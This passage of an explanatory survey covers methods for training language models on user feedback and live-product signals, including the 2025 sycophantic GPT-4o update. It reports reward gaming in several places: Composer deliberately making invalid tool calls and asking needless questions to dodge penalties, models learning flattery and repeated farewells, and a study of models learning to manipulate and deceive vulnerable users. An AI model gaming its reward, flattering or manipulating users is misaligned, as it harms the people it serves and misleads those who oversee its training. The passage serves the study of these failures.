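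| Rephrasing | "I'm asking if he can actually use this clause" | The answer missed the point. If the next one is better, the two form a comparison | 37 |
| Correction | "No, the law changed in May" | The answer was wrong, and this is what to change | 18 |
| Complaint | "That's wrong" | The answer was wrong | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure? Even for 8%?" | Something was missing, but the answer may have been on the right track | 24 |
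| Praise | "Thanks, that's clear" | The user was satisfied | 9 |

The cases come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 models. One researcher read 300 conversations, discarded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. A second annotator reread some of the conversations, and the two annotators' agreement on which messages contained feedback had a kappa of 0.65, similar to the German physicians' agreement on correctness.

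Users rarely praise a good answer because praise does little for them, whereas complaining about a bad one may get them a better answer. Conversation logs are therefore a much better source of suspected mistakes than of confirmed good answers.

Some products need other categories. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) includes one for when a shopper has to state a constraint that the agent could have inferred from her profile, and another for when she abandons the task.

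Finding the feedback automatically is harder than defining it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the open model Mixtral search the same conversations. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) matched the researcher's, and it missed over 40% of the passages the researcher had marked. Some of the apparent mistakes were debatable, such as a follow-up question that could be either a new request or a sign that the previous answer had left something out.

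The researchers ran this search on the whole collection and found about 174,000 examples. They then fine-tuned three small pretrained models on the answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned versions 69% to 82% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that the praise was useful, because a pretrained model hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant, so almost any set of reasonable answers would have helped.

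### Turning replies into a reward model

Much of the later research uses WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. Users got free access in exchange for permission to share their chats. WildChat is closer to normal use than the LMSYS data because its conversations cover everyday tasks, whereas many LMSYS users came to test models. Still, people who agree to publish their chats may avoid the private questions they would ask elsewhere.

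*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used WildChat to train a reward model without comparisons by annotators. A model first classified 10,000 follow-up messages, of which about 82% carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got a very different result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They annotated 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing and requests for clarification as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues told their model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly expressed approval or criticism.

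The WildReward pipeline has five steps:

1. Remove conversations that would be hard to interpret, such as those that depend on images, web searches or outside documents. Keep only English and Chinese.
2. Have gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sort each follow-up into one of five levels: rejection, error correction, unclear, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. If the evidence is weak, it should choose "unclear".
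3. Relabel an unclear message as positive if its content closely resembles that of a message with positive feedback at most two turns away. This added about 12,310 positive examples, although the researchers checked the idea on only 20.
4. Look for complaints about refusals and correct the label if the refusal was justified.
5. Discard the messages that are still unclear and number the other four levels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

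This leaves about 186,000 examples. Some of the labels depend partly on the model's own judgment. When a user's message is unclear, the instructions in the second step let the model assess the answer itself and mark it as positive if it is good or rejected if it is bad.

The four levels have an order, but the distance from 1 to 2 needn't equal the distance from 3 to 4. Peng and colleagues therefore train the reward model on three yes-or-no questions: is the label above 1, above 2, and above 3? If $\ell$ is the true label and $p_k$ is the predicted probability that it is above $k$, the loss is:

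$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\ell > k)\log p_k + \mathbb{1}(\ell \le k)\log(1 - p_k)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score for an answer is the average label that the model predicts:

$$R(x, y) = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3$$

The loss is larger when the prediction is further from the user's actual reaction. For example, if the three probabilities for an answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, its score is 2.6. If the user showed positive engagement (level 3), the loss is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.72$. If the user pointed out an error (level 2), it is 1.13, and if the user rejected the answer outright (level 1), it is 3.32.

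Unlike comparisons, these labels fix the level of the score, so a 4 means the same thing for every request. However, they measure the user's satisfaction, so the tenant's "thanks, that's clear" would give the confident wrong answer the highest possible label.

The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test of choosing correct answers over more polished wrong ones, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0% and beat only one of the eight. WildReward was also used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama generated eight answers to each new request and was trained with DPO to prefer the answer WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with a rise to 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs.

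Among feedback datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models.

### The 572 refusals

When the assistant refuses a dangerous request, the user may well make a sincere complaint even though the refusal was right. The fourth step of the pipeline corrected about 572 labels in cases like this.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of the corrections by retraining the smaller WildReward model (4 billion parameters) without them. They tested it on harmful requests, where it should score a refusal above an answer, and on harmless ones, where it should do the opposite.

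| | Correct on harmful requests | Correct on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| With the corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model had learned to rate answers above refusals almost regardless of the request. Answering is the right choice when the request is harmless, so the model's score on harmless requests went up.

The 572 labels are only 0.3% of the data, but refusals are also rare. Liu and colleagues found that less than 1% of WildChat's answers were refusals. If the same is true of the 186,000 examples, the corrections affected at least 30% of the refusals in the reward model's training data. Refusals also tend to use the same few phrases, which makes "refusals are bad" an easy rule to learn. Unlike these systematic errors, 572 random label errors would probably have made little difference.

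But the corrections may not account for the whole drop. Leaving out the positive examples from the third step, which have no obvious connection to refusals, also lowered the score on harmful requests, from 90.4% to 68.3%. The score seems quite sensitive to changes in the data.

### Learning from each word of an answer

A label from 1 to 4 leaves out most of what a user writes. If the tenant replies "No, the law changed in May", the reward model learns that the answer was bad but not which part was wrong. The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues uses the message itself. It relies on models often being able to improve an answer after seeing the user's reaction.

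For each exchange $(x, y, o)$, the model first computes the probability $q_i$ of each token $y_i$ of the recorded answer, given the request and the tokens before it. It then does this again with the user's next message $o$ added to the request, along with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. This gives a second probability, $q_i^{o}$. The training signal for token $i$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

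$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i^{o}}{q_i}$$

$A_i$ is positive if the token becomes more likely once the model has seen the user's message, and negative if it becomes less likely. It then replaces the bracket in the reinforcement learning update, with a separate value for each token:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The aim is for the model to answer the next similar request as if it already knew about the complaint. Nobody has to rate the answer or write a better one.

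In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
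| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

The update makes the comma much less likely, so the model will more often stop after "YES". The probability of the last word hardly changes because the sentence is predictable once the model has started it. If the whole answer had received a single bad score, training would also have made "YES" less likely, even though the user had no objection to it.

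The name "self-distillation" comes from another way of describing the same update. Averaged over the tokens the model might write next, $A_i$ is the negative of a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_i \sim \pi_\theta}[A_i] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

Training therefore moves the model towards a copy of itself that has the user's next message in its context. This description is exact only for answers written by the model being trained, so it is an approximation for WildChat, whose answers came from older GPT models.

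The method doesn't need a separate step to remove messages without feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27\*4?", the values of $A_i$ were close to zero throughout the email. But some unrelated messages produced slightly positive values, as if the user had mildly approved of the response, so if the tenant changes the subject after the confident answer, training might make that answer a little more likely.

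A mistaken correction could do more damage. Suppose the tenant gets the hedged answer and replies, "But I signed it, so it must be binding." If the model defers to her, training makes "Probably not" less likely and pushes the model towards her mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's own reward, which isn't the same as giving a correct answer when the user is wrong about the law. They also warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

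They tested it on about 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback* (2024), which contains roughly 3% of WildChat and over-represents conversations with feedback. The table shows the change in each benchmark score in percentage points.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | Arena-Hard (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
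|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |

Most of the gains are small, but they don't come from copying the logged answers, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Which conversations were used also mattered. With a random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on maths and coding.

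*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) tested self-distillation on a different benchmark, with feedback from simulated users. The average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 49.8 to 48.7 for Ministral3-14B. Both models lost more than four points on tasks with long requests and long answers. Li and colleagues used self-distillation as a baseline for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning it. Even so, the benefit seems to depend a lot on the model and the task.

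### Does the feedback help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful. They collected conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the original request. They gave it only the request in one version, and added the old answer and the complaint in the other. They then fine-tuned two small models, using 20,000 of the new answers in each run, and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench.

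| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions in three of the four cases but hurt on the complex requests in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any of this training.

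Liu and colleagues suggest this is because WildBench requests are already clear and detailed. A model that has trained on answers to complaints learns to guess what users want but haven't mentioned, which can make it follow a precise request less closely. Poor detection of feedback may also have contributed. In their hand-annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. So some of the "complaints" in the training data were probably ordinary follow-up questions.

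Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found that users often praised a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage more. Training on praise could therefore reward going along with improper requests, as the 572 uncorrected complaints did.

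Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is much more useful than this suggests, and that model judges fail to detect the improvement it brings. They had models revise flawed answers with and without feedback, then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each revision had fixed the problem.

The researchers made some of the flawed answers by spoiling good ones, for example by swapping cause and effect or removing a crucial step. A model wrote the feedback for these, so the researchers knew it was correct. The rest came from 1,000 real cases of user feedback. The last column of the table covers cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. For these, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

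| Answers and revising model | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback | Judge preferred the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Spoiled, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In the third row, the judge chose the unrepaired answer 63% of the time and rated the rest as ties. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge seems to have favored those changes. Judges also did worse on problems that models couldn't fix without help, perhaps because models miss the same errors when judging as when revising.

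The results for the spoiled answers are convincing, because people who checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed with them well (kappa 0.81). For the real conversations, kappa was only 0.24 on 63 cases, so the judge's verdicts there are a poor guide to what a person would conclude.

The judge had to decide whether a revision did what the user asked, so its mistakes probably favored revisions written to satisfy the user, even when the user was wrong. If the tenant insisted that her signature made the clause binding, a revision that agreed with her could count as a repair. The increases from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are therefore mainly evidence that models can follow feedback, and weaker evidence that the answers became more correct. For the same reason, some of the judge's apparent errors in the last column may have been good decisions.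 If the judge's mistakes were random instead, they would tend to hide part of the benefit of feedback, and the true gain could be even larger.

The study also doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' result, because it didn't train any models. GPT-4 graded WildBench, so biased judging could explain part of the loss there, especially if judges miss more repairs on hard questions. But GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where it usually favoured the models trained with the complaints. Most plausibly, a correct, specific complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but training on many complaints can easily teach the wrong general lesson.

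More specific feedback also helped more. Qwen3-8B repaired 49% of the spoiled answers without feedback, 60% when the user only said the answer was wrong, 66% when the user named the problem, and 81% when the user explained how to fix it.

### Feedback for one person and feedback for everyone

A model can learn the wrong lesson from feedback by applying one person's wishes to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The second message helps the model answer that user, but a model that learned from it to make every pasta recipe vegan would annoy most people. They therefore had a model pick out feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. It selected only 47.9% of the feedback, and a person who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86% of them.

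A single message can contain both a fix and a preference. The tenant might write "The law changed in May, and please keep it short." Li and colleagues split messages into separate points and classify each one. A point is a fix if every good answer to the original request must satisfy it, and a preference, which may not suit other users, if only some good answers do. Anything ambiguous, contradictory or unrelated is unusable. In data from the WildReward pipeline, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as fixes, 42.9% as preferences and 37.7% as unusable. The share of fixes is much lower than 47.9%, but the two studies used different data, and Li and colleagues counted points rather than whole messages.

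The SLIFT method trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns only from fixes, through self-distillation, and changes how the model answers everyone. The second learns from preferences. It reads the request and the first add-on's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a revision. For example, it might learn that people who paste a contract clause usually want a short verdict first.

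On the benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised Ministral3-14B's average score from 49.8 to 53.2. When fixes and preferences shared the same add-on, the score reached only 51.1. With real feedback from WildChat, the model's win rate on similar conversations rose by only about one percentage point, but the model improved more on tests of instruction following and general answers.

Another model rated the first feedback on a task as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of cases with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of cases with real users. A method that works with simulated users may therefore do much worse with real ones.

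An alternative is to keep each user's feedback separate. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do this without retraining the model. In each past conversation $s$, they record the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) for its first answer, $h_{s,0}$, and for its answer after the user's feedback, $h_{s,1}$. They average the difference over the user's $S$ conversations:

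$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}\right)$$

When the user asks something new, the method adds a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations. A single follow-up may only reflect a change of topic, but if someone asks for shorter answers in many conversations, that preference should remain after averaging across them. On new topics, the best version of the method beat the unmodified Qwen3-8B by 241 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means winning about 80% of direct comparisons. However, all 40 users were simulated, and a model judged which answers they would like.

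Keeping each user's feedback separate also limits the harm from someone who praises unsafe answers, since the praise affects only that person's assistant. But if the tenant is right that the law changed in May, other tenants' assistants don't learn from the correction.

### When users fix the answer themselves

Some users supply the correct answer by editing what the model wrote. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) used such edits to train a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud. The tool suggests a piece of code for the programmer's file, and the programmer accepts, changes or replaces it. *Echo* treats the code that finally remains as what the tool should have suggested.

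To find this code, the system records the text immediately before and after the cursor at the time of the suggestion. It tracks the gap between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then extracts whatever is in the gap. This is often much more than the tool should have suggested at once, so another model cuts it down to the next logical piece. Further checks remove broken code, passwords and personal information. The dataset also includes some cases where the tool should have suggested nothing.

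The result is a demonstration, $y^*$, and the tool trains on it with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. Unlike an annotator, the programmer knows the project and has to work with the code afterward. With 50,000 of these examples, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The researchers kept adjusting the pipeline during this time, so the internal figures don't isolate the effect of any one part of it. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the code was correct.

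The final code isn't a checked label either. Dong and colleagues note that a programmer may settle for a quick workaround, which the tool would then learn to suggest to others. Still, a programmer usually has a reason to fix code that doesn't run. The tenant has no such reason to rewrite a wrong answer about her lease, and she probably wouldn't have asked if she knew how to correct it.

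## Training live products on what users do

A developer can train on user behaviour once, from an old log, or keep training while the product runs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the first approach as still the norm for coding agents, with developers extracting feedback from past interactions and using it in a later round of training. In the second approach, the developer releases a model, records what users do with its answers, turns that into a reward, updates the model, and tests the new version before releasing it. The process then repeats with the new version's answers.

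At each step the developer measures one thing and treats it as a sign of another.

| Step | What the developer measures | What the developer takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | The current model's answers to real requests | How the model behaves in real use |
| Record | Clicks, edits, reactions and follow-up messages | What each user thought of the answer |
| Reward | A number computed from that behaviour | How good the answer was |
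| Update | The average reward over a large batch | How useful the model is |
| Test | Scores on a fixed set of tasks | Whether the update broke anything |
| Release | User behaviour under the old and new versions | Whether users are better off |

Developers usually make the last comparison between versions with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. This is a good way to find out which version causes more of a given user behaviour. But if training rewarded the same behaviour, the test isn't an independent check, because anything that gets undeserved approval in training will probably get it in the test too.

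### When to make a suggestion

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, runs a simple version of this loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type or move the cursor, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025.

Unwanted suggestions distract the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used a separate filter for this. The filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used the reward to train the model itself to make this decision.

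Suppose the model should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor's basic scheme gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. More generally, for a threshold $\tau$, the rewards are $1-\tau$, $-\tau$ and 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

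A suggestion's average reward is positive exactly when $p > \tau$. At $\tau = 0.25$, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should make it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so suggesting nothing is better. The model doesn't need to be given $p$, because training for a higher average reward pushes it to act as if it had a good estimate of $p$.

The threshold also sets the penalty for distracting the user with an unwanted suggestion. At 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, while at 50% it would make up for only one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

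The reinforcement learning update gives an unbiased estimate only if the current model produced the suggestions. After each update, the recorded suggestions come from a slightly outdated model, so Cursor releases the new model and collects fresh data. In September 2025, releasing a model and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

The loop collects no reactions to suggestions that the model withholds, which is the selective labels problem again. If the model almost never makes suggestions in some unusual programming language, it gets little evidence that programmers using it would now accept them. Randomness in the model's behavior helps only if the model still makes those suggestions from time to time.

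The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if they used to accept 30 out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The benefit was therefore mostly fewer interruptions, which the reward was designed to achieve.

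### A new version every five hours

By March 2026, Cursor was also using a loop like this for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argues that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real use avoids the need to simulate the programmer.

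Each round starts with billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of the model. Software in the editor records what programmers do, and Cursor converts this into rewards, which it uses to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A round takes about five hours, which is possible partly because programmers usually react to an edit within an hour.

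In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays is better evidence than an accepted suggestion, because the programmer has had time to run the code and delete it. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, and people may complain less about a faster tool even if its code is no better. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how often users complained before the change, so it is hard to tell how much the differences matter.

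Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then began deliberately making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Training encouraged broken calls without ever rewarding them, probably because valid attempts at hard tasks usually failed and earned negative rewards. Each update would have made valid attempts less likely and other outputs more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

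In the second, Composer could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking the programmer to clarify the request, because part of its reward depended on its edits. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then earns −0.2 on average, while a question earns 0. Tab's reward has the same structure, but Tab is meant to be able to earn zero by doing nothing, whereas a programmer who has asked Composer for a change usually wants it.

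Some of these questions would have been useful, which made the problem harder to spot in any single conversation. Across all conversations, the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

### What a heart measures

Running code often shows whether it works, but users' reactions to a chatbot's answers usually reveal less about whether the answers are good. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's assistant partly on "love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a message.

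The researchers chose hearts because they are easy to interpret and correlate with continued use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations don't establish that giving users answers that get more hearts would make them stay.

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example, although most users who didn't react probably just didn't bother.

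The predictor was good at predicting hearts. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues also found that training a model on ratings of single answers instead of comparisons made it only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers.

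But the predictor was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. It favoured warm, encouraging language, and it favoured farewells because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The predictor also tended to score justified refusals low. Filtering the data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward during training.

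They then trained three versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. For each request, the model wrote four responses and trained on the one with the best score. All three versions used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for hearts. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million requests.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
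|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,280. About 21,000 more responses per million contained "bye". At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

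Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages don't mean much because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, whose zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. A gap of 0.25 between two answers means that a judge would prefer the better one about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. The loss at the highest weight was therefore noticeable but not enormous. It is unclear whether the increase in hearts justified this loss, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

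### Which signals Meta kept

Another Meta team had more time to find out which signals were useful. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained predictors for five kinds of behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only the predictors for continuing and for a thumbs-up.

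Even these didn't serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. They helped to rank several candidate responses to the same message, so that the best could go into the data for supervised fine-tuning. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The researchers had found four biases that made direct training on user signals too easy to exploit:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions.
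- Users tended to react at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor favoured flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could do well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affected the score of the latest response, even if that response had nothing to do with it.

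The third and fourth biases are less harmful when a developer compares candidate responses to the same message, because the candidates share the type of conversation and everything that came before. The first two biases remain, so a response that says goodbye can still score higher than one that asks a useful question.

Annotators' judgements didn't prevent over-optimisation either. The twelfth version beat its predecessor on 70.7% of requests according to a reward model for public traffic, but on only 43.7% according to one for internal traffic. Among real users, it barely changed how many engaged (+0.05%) and reduced the amount they engaged by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

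In an A/B test, they also found that a model trained on requests from conversations with the latest version got 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on requests from older versions. This supports Cursor's preference for short loops, but a short loop also amplifies a bad signal sooner, and engagement can be a bad signal. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, but this doesn't establish that people were better off for spending more time with the characters.

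### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a case in which a user said he would stop taking his medication and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of him.

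Users posted many such examples on social media. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It announced the reversal on Tuesday, four days after the release (CNN, 2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

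A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Let the total reward be a weighted sum of a primary reward and a user reward:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{primary}} + w_2 R_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose the primary reward gives the hedged answer to the tenant 0.8 and the confident one 0.6, while the user reward gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The hedged answer has the higher total only if the user reward's weight is less than 40% of the primary reward's ($0.2\,w_1 > 0.5\,w_2$). With $w_1 = 1$, the hedged answer's total is 0.05 higher than the confident one's at $w_2 = 0.3$ and 0.05 lower at $w_2 = 0.5$. Under the exact solution with $\beta = 0.05$ and equal starting probabilities, its share falls from 73% to 27%. Two changes that each use up part of the margin can therefore look harmless separately but together reverse which answer is preferred. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

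The company's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test covered a small number of users and measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like the new version, as expected, because training had rewarded approval, which the test also measured. If lower accuracy reduces the share of thumbs-up ratings by one percentage point and extra flattery raises it by three, the test would show a two-point improvement.

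Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers instead. OpenAI also says that the hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, makes the decision look worse. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone specifically warned that the candidate, called "HH" internally, was too sycophantic. Management approved HH despite the warning, after it had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. In both accounts, staff had doubts, but the accounts differ on how clearly staff expressed them.

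The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These figures don't measure the harm that this update did, because the investigation covers much more than the update, which was fully available for only a few days.

Afterwards OpenAI made sycophancy tests part of its release process. It committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, let some users try new versions before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

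These are good changes, especially the willingness to overrule a favourable test. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That promise is less convincing. If the Times is right, HH won because people returned more often, which is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and people can keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), thought that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

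### Learning whom to manipulate

A model could treat most people well and exploit only those who reward it for bad behaviour, which would be harder to notice than flattery that annoys many users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this possibility with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. Each round of training used ratings of the latest model's responses, as it would in a live product.

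A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one answer, so it doesn't provide the pairs that DPO needs. Williams and colleagues used a related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). With $f = 1$ for a thumbs-up, $f = -1$ for a thumbs-down, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ again the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, the loss for one rated answer is essentially:

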